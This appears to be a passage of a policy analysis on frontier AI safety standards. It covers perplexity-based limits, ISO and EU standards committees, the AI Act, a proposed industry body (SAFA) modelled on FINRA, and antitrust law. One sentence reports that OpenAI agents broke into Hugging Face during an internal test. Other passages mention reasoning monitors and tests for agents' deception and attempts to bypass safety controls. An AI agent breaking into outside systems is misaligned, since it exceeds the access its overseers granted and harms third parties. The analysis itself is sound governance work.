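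PYMNTS also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. This is true, but it is a smaller problem for the proposal than the others, since a limit on development is meant to track ability and an inaccurate model can still be dangerous. A more serious problem is that the lowest possible score is unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to accompany larger jumps in ability, so limits at equal intervals would not mark equal increases in danger. Nobody can infer a specific danger from a score either. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

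Sam Altman endorsed the proposal, but it is still far from a standard. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki gave neither a value for the first limit nor a date for it to take effect. His one example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how it would be measured and who would verify it. These gaps raise the same problems as the biology clause. A company at the limit would have a strong incentive to argue that its monitoring was good enough, and "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" leaves at least as much to judgement as "meaningful counterfactual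 assistance".

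## Formal standards committees and the laws that rely on them

Pachocki's proposal leaves its key numbers for others to set. In most industries, accredited standards committees do this kind of work. They have fixed procedures for proposing a text, collecting objections and voting, and in the European Union the resulting standard can determine whether the company or the regulator bears the burden of proof. These committees are also slow. The first standard under the EU's AI Act took almost three and a half years from the European Commission's request to legal recognition, and it covers quality management, which is easier to agree on than dangerous abilities.

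### From a proposal to a published standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as Germany's DIN or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which nominate the experts and cast the votes. A project starts with a form explaining why existing standards are not enough. An ISO *New Work Item Proposal* for a guide to generative AI risks, for example, argued that no standard defined who was responsible for what, so a company could end up with duties for risks it could not control. The national bodies then vote on whether to open the project. Experts who are not ready for that vote can first explore the subject as a preliminary work item.

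A working group writes a draft, and the national bodies send comments that the group has to answer. The national bodies then vote on the nearly finished text, which ISO calls a Draft International Standard. The European bodies call the equivalent stage the public enquiry. At ISO, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO ignores negative votes that come without technical reasons. A final vote may follow. After publication, the members decide at least every five years whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard.

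ISO's rules define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. A single company therefore cannot veto a clause, but a group of companies that keeps objecting can delay it for a long time.

ISO gives each project a timetable. It listed a security project on a 36-month track in April 2026 (ISO, 2026) and others on 24-month tracks in June (ISO, 2026). The European standard on quality management for AI providers, EN 18286, took longer. The Commission requested it in May 2023, and the enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the final vote as closed on 11 June 2026. The ISO examples in the table come from the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*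 (2025).

| Stage | Who acts | Time in a recent AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Request or proposal, then drafting | Experts in a working group | 29 months for EN 18286 |
| Comments on a committee draft | National bodies | 10 weeks for ISO/IEC 42007, on certification schemes |
| Vote on the nearly finished text | National bodies | 12 weeks for EN 18286, and for ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight |
| Answering comments and final vote | Working group, then national bodies | 20 weeks for EN 18286 |
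| Periodic review | National bodies | At least every five years |

Drafting took up most of the time spent on EN 18286. Even if every ballot had lasted only a day, the standard would still have taken more than two years.

### Who sits, who votes and who pays

National bodies cast the votes in these committees after consulting their own members. Companies have no vote, and their employees attend as experts nominated by a national body. A company with offices in many countries can still take part in several national discussions at once.

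Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for a November 2025 meeting of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, according to ETUC. More than 250 experts from over 35 countries attended the April 2026 meeting in Singapore of SC 42, the ISO and IEC counterpart to JTC 21, according to InDiplomacy (2026).

Experts or their employers usually pay for the time and travel that committee work requires. A large developer can include standards work in an employee's job, but a charity or a small firm often cannot. In a presentation to committee officers, the trade union body ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardizers could afford to take part. The EU subsidises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The annual grants average €1.65 million for the small-business body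 SBS, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental body ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. This money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to lifts. A separate programme has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts in digital standards, an average of roughly €7,800 each.

The subsidized groups cannot vote. To influence the result, ETUC would have to persuade 34 national bodies, and it does not have 34 experts to send. It can publish a formal opinion on a draft, but it says this right has "limited teeth". The groups do influence drafting. SBS runs the working group on risk management and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

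Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the European AI committee. The Commission replied with a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey does not settle the matter, because the Commission has no official figures, the committee's membership list does not show who employs each expert, and the "independents" may include consultants with industry clients. A count of experts also does not show who does most of the writing.

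### The committees now working on AI

SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. Most cover general matters such as vocabulary, data quality and management. Guidance on generative AI risks was still in development, although Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568* shows that the vote to open the project began in October 2024.

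A few of SC 42's projects are more relevant to frontier safety. ISO/IEC 42119-8 would standardise how testers benchmark language models and "red-team" them, meaning attack them on purpose to find failures. Singapore announced the proposal in April 2026. Another project would define the data that companies record when they report an AI incident. ISO lists it as approved, with a working group's draft.

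James Gealy, who co-wrote the Oxford comparison, is leading a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) described the item as new in May. The members had not yet voted to open a project, so even a 24-month track would not produce a standard before mid-2028.

In the United States, ANSI accredits other organisations to develop standards. One of them, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), has a project on frontier AI. In ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, INCITS invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a framework for managing risks such as advanced cyber or biological threats. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project. Somebody needed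 to turn the forum's guidance into requirements, and INCITS could do so under rules that let outsiders object. It may not, because a "framework" can also end up as advice too general for any company to break.

JTC 21 has the most urgent deadlines. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. By October 2026, JTC 21 had finished only the quality management standard. Experts filed more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions on the risk management draft. The Commission found that the cybersecurity draft needed many improvements, so its drafters began a comprehensive rewrite.

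In September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The following month, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experienced experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry vote was positive, the boards could publish a standard without a final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. EN 18286 apparently still had a final vote.

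### How a European standard gains legal force

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mostly on how people use it, for example to screen job applicants or assess credit. The law states the duty in general terms, and EN 18286 fills in the details. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system.

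A standard that the European Commission requests legally becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it then benefit from a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For example, if a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, the regulator has to show that the company's procedures do not satisfy Article 17. The company can still choose another method, but it then has to persuade the regulator that its procedures satisfy the article.

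EN 18286 has had this status since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption covers only Article 17. A provider with excellent quality records could still be breaking the rules on accuracy or human oversight.

The Commission checks the committee's drafts before accepting them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. Their checklist covers whether a text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce its tests. OpenAI's criterion of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would probably fail both checks.

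The Commission also rejected the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to satisfy Article 17. It found that the standard and the Act have fundamentally different concepts of risk. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, unlike ISO's general approach. The same difficulty with vocabulary appeared in the Oxford comparison.

If a finished standard is inadequate, the Commission can refuse to cite it and can write its own "common specifications". Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

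### The code of practice for general-purpose models

None of the ten requested areas covers the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires providers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice explains how they can do this. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with help from the Commission's AI Office and comments from companies, researchers and civil society.

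The code's Safety and Security chapter borrows heavily from the companies' own frameworks. Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that defines tiers of risk, explains how the company will test for them and sets out which safeguards apply. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks contain most of these elements.

The code also sets specific requirements where many of the company texts were vague. One commitment, analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires a signatory to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The signatory must describe this division in its framework and give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

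Signatories also have less freedom to choose which dangers to cover. The code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework three months before the code appeared, but it signed the code, so it has to assess its models in Europe for harmful manipulation.

The companies still keep considerable discretion. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can then question, so two signatories could set different limits on acceptable risk and both follow the code. Terms such as "appropriate" resources also need interpretation, and the Commission's publication ends with priorities and a checklist for providers. Outsiders can compare that checklist with what a company does, which they could not do when only the company's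 staff did the interpreting.

A code is legally weaker than a harmonised standard. Signatories can use it to show how they comply with the Act, but they get no presumption of conformity, and national standards bodies never voted on the text. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, although the Act's duties still apply to it.

### Late standards and the postponed duties

The Commission originally wanted the high-risk standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to a European Parliament research note summarised in the Cypriot newspaper Politis (*Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*). Companies were due to face the first high-risk duties in August 2026 without the standards meant to explain them.

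In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of these duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a final start date in case these were never ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The amended law came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the law's stated reasons for the postponement are the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

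The fixed dates improve the committee's incentives. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that wanted the duties to start later would have gained from every extra round of comments. There is no evidence that any company delayed the work for this reason, and Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical experts for most of the lost time. With fixed dates, the duties will apply whether or not a company can rely on a presumption of conformity, so it has good reason to want the standards finished.

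### Do private committees end up making public policy?

Some choices in a standard look technical but decide how other people will be treated, such as how often a fraud-detection system may accuse an innocent person. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making under the draft AI Act. These bodies are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. Industry has far more resources to take part in them than civil society does, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over what they write.

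The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wants to keep the two kinds of choice separate. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, it insists that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights. This separation is hard to maintain in AI safety. The invented 10-percentage-point limit in the biology clause is a statistical threshold, but it also sets how much extra danger the public has to accept.

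The Commission defends the system by arguing that turning legal duties into specifications takes people with technical and industry experience, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This is a good reason to include company engineers on the committees, but a weaker reason to let them outnumber everyone else.

The system is also more open than a company's own policy process. During the public enquiry, anybody in a member country can comment on a draft, even without belonging to a standards body. But the text is nearly finished by then, and under the emergency measures of October 2025 the committee may defer the comments to the next edition.

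Finally, public authorities have some control. In its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor standards work and check the final drafts. Seven Commission officials now follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. But the Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. It could reject an error rate too high for the Act, but the committee would choose between two lawful rates, and a vaguer law leaves the committee more such choices.

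More public control could also damage European standardisation. Hennessy argues in *European standardization in flux* that the EU has robust ways to interfere in technical standard-setting, but that using them could put the system's integrity and legitimacy at risk.

The defence is weakest on secrecy. The public cannot see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or list of participants, and the committee's code of conduct restricts what members may reveal about each other. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in the *Public.Resource.Org* case that the public interest required certain harmonised standards to be disclosed, because they form part of EU law. The Commission replies that drafts and minutes are not law, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

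Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, was not satisfied, and pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. In November she asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The critics have the better argument, because publishing minutes and the names of experts' employers might make some experts more guarded but would not deprive the committee of their knowledge.

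Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar, is more worried about a committee producing nothing. In Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, he argues that companies then define compliance themselves. Their internal documents determine what the law means in practice, and courts may later judge the companies by that meaning. His example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. There was no published standard for acceptable errors, which might have forced an earlier correction. Cofone's test for a rule is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices.

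*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) makes a similar comparison but is more optimistic. It defends open, voluntary standards as the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach. For frontier AI, even a committee with uneven attendance and closed minutes is an improvement on the usual alternative, a company's own framework that outsiders have no right to comment on before it takes effect.

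However, a harmonised standard also protects the companies that follow it. If its threshold is too weak, a regulator who suspects danger must first overcome the presumption of conformity. A company framework gives no such protection, so a weak standard with legal force could leave the public worse off than no standard.

### Which parts of a standard can last

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated test is no longer useful for comparing the best models.

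A committee that opened a 24-month project in July 2025 and chose this test as its measure of ability would publish its standard in July 2027, ten months after the test stopped distinguishing between the best models. With a review only every five years, the standard could remain in effect until 2032.

Other parts of a standard age much more slowly. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, separates management-system standards, which deal with roles, risk processes and continuous improvement, from other types of AI standard. A rule that a named person must approve each release does not go out of date when models improve. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are both management-system standards, and OpenAI and Anthropic hold certificates for the latter, according to the policy institute CEPA. Such standards last because they set few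 limits on how capable a model may be, but this also means a company could satisfy one and still release a dangerous model.

A standard for frontier safety would need both kinds of content, on different schedules.

| Part of the standard | How long it could stand | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, who checks, what they record | Years | Does not depend on what models can do |
| Definitions and the baseline date | Years | Moving the baseline would hide a gradual rise in risk |
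| How much added danger is acceptable | Years, with an open vote to change it | A judgement about the public's interests |
| Named tests and pass marks | Months | Models outgrow them |
| Ways of drawing out a model's abilities | Until the next major release | New tools reveal abilities that older methods miss |
| Required safeguards | Months | Attackers find ways around them |

A committee could put the short-lived parts in a separate list and let a small technical group update it. It could also avoid naming tests. The biology clause requires an outside assessor to choose secret tasks for each trial, so the tasks can become harder without anybody amending the text. The committee would specify only what makes a task suitable, such as being harmless and resembling a real step in making a weapon.

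Both methods move power from the committee to a smaller group. The list's editors, or the assessor, could make the standard much stricter or much weaker by changing the tests, without the comments and national votes that give a committee its claim to legitimacy. One safeguard would be to let them replace a test immediately but require the full committee to confirm the change within a year. The committee would also need to be the only one to decide how much danger is acceptable.

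European law makes quick changes harder still. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, such as EN 18286:2026, after checking its content. If a new edition changed the tests, the Commission would have to assess and cite it before companies could rely on it. If the tests were in an outside list that changed every few months, the Commission would have to give legal force to tests it had not yet read. The code of practice, which took about nine months to write, avoids this problem because it carries no presumption of conformity.

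## The self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

An industry body with its own technical staff could replace an outdated test within weeks, which a formal standards committee cannot do. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry funds it and it sets and enforces rules for its members, but it works under a government regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken up Hassabis's idea, but they plan to start their body without a government regulator above it.

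### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis suggested that the United States establish a "Standards Body" under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire leading researchers and pay for enough computing power to test the largest models. He did not specify how many seats the developers would have or who would appoint the independent members, so it is unclear whether those members could outvote the companies funding the body.

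The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". It would encourage developers of these models to publish technical descriptions of them, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund safety research. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to models below the thresholds, which would exempt most start-ups and universities.

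The body would update the benchmarks as AI improves, and how it did so would affect which developers and models it reviewed. If it set the threshold at the level of the best models of July 2026 and left it there, many smaller developers would probably cross it within a few years. If it raised the threshold as the best models improved, only the leading companies would stay under review. Another developer could then release a model in 2028 that matched the best of 2026 without any review, even if that model could still help someone build a weapon. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this problem, but it would bring more small developers under the rules.

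At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so a company that handed over a model two days before release would comply. Once the assessments proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis gave no date for this second stage and did not say who would judge whether the assessments were effective.

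The assessments would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, testers could also look for deception and attempts to bypass safety controls. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult the developers when writing its first tests, but would later write "held-out" tests, which the developers have not seen and so cannot train a model to pass.

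Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if necessary. This is the most far-reaching power in his proposal, and he did not explain who would decide to use it or what would happen to a company that refused.

The proposed review would happen shortly before release, so it would not cover dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Such a review could not have prevented this.

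### From a White House draft to a private plan

The idea quickly attracted support. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would also have overseen the new body.

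The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not get enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

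The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three companies were already discussing a joint body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

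Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. By early December 2026, none of the three companies had announced that SAFA had opened.

### What the authority would do

李 lists four planned functions for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors.

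Of the five powers over a safety standard, SAFA would mainly have the powers to write, interpret and amend. It would help outsiders check compliance, but the companies have not said what it could do to a developer that broke the rules. Interpreting the existing commitments could be its most useful early job. For example, OpenAI's staff currently decide what counts as "meaningful" assistance to a novice, and SAFA could give all three companies the same definition.

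The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and want SAFA to add its own. They have not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

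The doubts about CAISI are reasonable. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year, although its job is much larger. Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the centre was thought to have lost influence in a struggle within the administration over AI policy. The administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he had worked for Anthropic. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test a frontier model, so a testing body that rules out their former employees will struggle to find qualified staff.

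An industry body would find it hard to match CAISI on tests that require classified knowledge, such as which steps in making a nuclear weapon a model must not explain. Hassabis's plan therefore had the new body working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests. A private body could arrange this, but it would need the government's cooperation.

SAFA's leaders have also not been chosen. People under discussion for its senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to 李, the group had not yet approached all of these people.

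Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but each could have a conflict of interest. METR assesses models for OpenAI and might apply to SAFA for accreditation, and Christiano might have to advise on a dispute involving OpenAI. SAFA could require advisers to stand aside in such cases if it had enough other experts to replace them.

Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to join SAFA's first round of assessments, though its standards could apply to them later if their models reach its thresholds. Because SAFA would set those thresholds, its founders could influence which of their competitors had to follow its rules.

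### How FINRA works

FINRA gets most of its strength from the law. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public in the United States must belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokerages. More than 3,000 firms are members.

FINRA writes its own rules but normally needs the SEC's approval to put a new one into effect. It files each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves it only if it is consistent with securities law. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, which makes it harder for brokerages to control what FINRA proposes.

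FINRA's staff inspect member firms and can demand documents and testimony. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. If the staff find a violation, they can bring a case before a hearing panel. The losing side can appeal to a council within FINRA, and a firm or broker that loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The penalties include fines, suspension and expulsion. An expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public because the law requires firms that do so to be members. Someone expelled from a private club can usually carry on without it.

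### Weak enforcement at FINRA

Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over investors. Kahn also cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said that its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

In 2021, FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to that time on the trading app Robinhood. The penalty included a $57 million fine, about 6 per cent of Robinhood's $959 million revenue in the previous year. The same fine would have little effect on a frontier developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, because it would be less than 1 per cent of that revenue.

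Another criticism concerns FINRA's power to label a high-risk brokerage a "restricted firm". Under a rule that took effect in 2022, FINRA looks at a firm's disciplinary history, customer complaints and links to brokers from expelled firms, and compares the firm with others of similar size. A restricted firm may have to set money aside, so that customers who win claims against it are more likely to be paid.

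Kahn describes findings by SLCG Economic Consulting that FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. Using public records, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has some commercial interest in the subject. The rule also lets FINRA's staff consider information that is not public, and it gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting its own staff. Some of the 13 firms may therefore have escaped the label for good reasons, but investors had no way to tell whether they had or whether FINRA had been lenient.

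An AI authority could likewise have a detailed procedure for declaring a developer's safeguards inadequate and never use it. Expelling a member would also be harder for SAFA than for FINRA, which can lose one of its 3,000 firms without much effect on its budget. If SAFA depended on three large companies, it could lose a third of its income and much of its influence by expelling one.

### What is missing without a regulator

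The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's original proposal and with what was known about SAFA in early December 2026.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokerages that serve the public | Voluntary at first; later, frontier models must pass to enter the US market | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | The SEC | Federal oversight, with no agency named | No government approval planned |
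| Access to information | Can demand documents and testimony | Developers share models before release | No known power to demand anything |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Exclusion from the US market in the second stage | Not set out |
| Appeals | The SEC, then a federal court | Not described | Not set out |
| Protection from antitrust law | For conduct that the SEC supervises closely | Would depend on the law that created it | None |

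A voluntary body can fine a member that has agreed to pay, but the member can leave if the fine outweighs the value of staying. SAFA would also have reason to avoid any requirement that might drive away Google or OpenAI. FINRA faces less of this pressure because a brokerage that leaves has to give up most of its business.

A regulator also protects members from the authority. If SAFA misread a test and told the public that a model was unsafe, the developer could lose customers and would have no independent agency to appeal to. SAFA could set up an arbitration panel, but SAFA or its members would probably choose the arbitrators.

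Putting the SEC in charge would not be enough to restore government oversight. The SEC's power to register securities associations covers brokers and dealers, and an executive order could not extend it to AI developers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders under its own statute, so Kahn's description of the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations is too narrow. Congress passed a law first in both industries, and an AI body with compulsory membership would need one too.

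### Rivals and open-model developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a 13 September post quoted in The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but argued that the dispute is about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has made a similar accusation of "moat digging", where the moat is a set of rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones cannot.

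Cohere competes with the companies it criticises. Hassabis's plan exempts models below the frontier, so Cohere would not have to pay for any tests if its models fell below the thresholds. The exemption answers the complaint about costs, but not the one about who writes the rules. Hassabis expected the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. Banks and hospitals might then prefer to buy from companies with the title, which would be helping to fund the body that awards it.

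Developers of open models have a separate concern. They publish a model's weights for others to download, run and change, and they cannot recall the copies. SAFA might require a developer to monitor its users or to block an account used for attacks. OpenAI can do both because customers normally reach its models through its own servers, but an open developer can do neither. Such a rule could therefore amount to a ban on open frontier models.

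Such a rule could still be right, because attackers can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and a dangerous model needs more testing before release if nobody can withdraw it afterwards. But closed developers would also gain commercially if open models disappeared. Open developers therefore need a vote on the rules, which an exemption from the first assessments does not give them. Hassabis's proposal reserved places on the board for open-source representatives, but it is unclear whether SAFA will do the same.

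Sacks repeated the argument about costs after Amodei proposed mandatory safety rules on 30 November. He called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that businesses building many small custom models cannot. The argument is much weaker against rules that apply only above a high capability threshold, though it would strengthen if the threshold stayed fixed while ordinary models improved.

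### How antitrust law limits a private standard

Competitors who agree on a standard also agree, in effect, not to sell products that fail it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and they look closely at how the standards body reached its decision. In two Supreme Court cases, a company had used an industry safety code against a rival.

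*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was about the pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. A private association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments turn into law. The code allowed steel pipes, and a manufacturer of cheaper plastic ones asked the association to approve them as well. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390.

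There was some scientific basis for the steel companies' argument that burning plastic pipes could release toxic fumes, and the companies had followed the association's formal rules. The Supreme Court still let the antitrust verdict against the steel producer Allied Tube stand. It explained that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. SAFA could face the same kind of claim if closed developers outvoted open ones on a rule that only closed developers could follow. A good technical argument would help its defence, but the voting procedure would also have to be fair.

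*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) arose from an interpretation of the society's safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel had begun selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chairman of the committee responsible for the part of the code covering such devices. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman then wrote the answer. The answer suggested that such devices were unsafe, and the competitor's salespeople showed it to customers.

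The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The volunteers had appeared to speak for the society, and customers trusted the reply because it came on the society's letterhead. SAFA would face the same risk if engineers on loan from Google or Anthropic decided whether a competitor's safeguards met the standard. It could reduce the risk by having its own staff make these decisions and by letting the affected company respond before SAFA published an interpretation.

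A coordinated slowdown would be harder to defend than either of these activities. If three competitors agree to delay their next models, customers have fewer products to choose from for a while, and courts are suspicious of agreements to restrict supply. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an argument that competition itself was dangerous, and held that only Congress could make such an exception to antitrust law.

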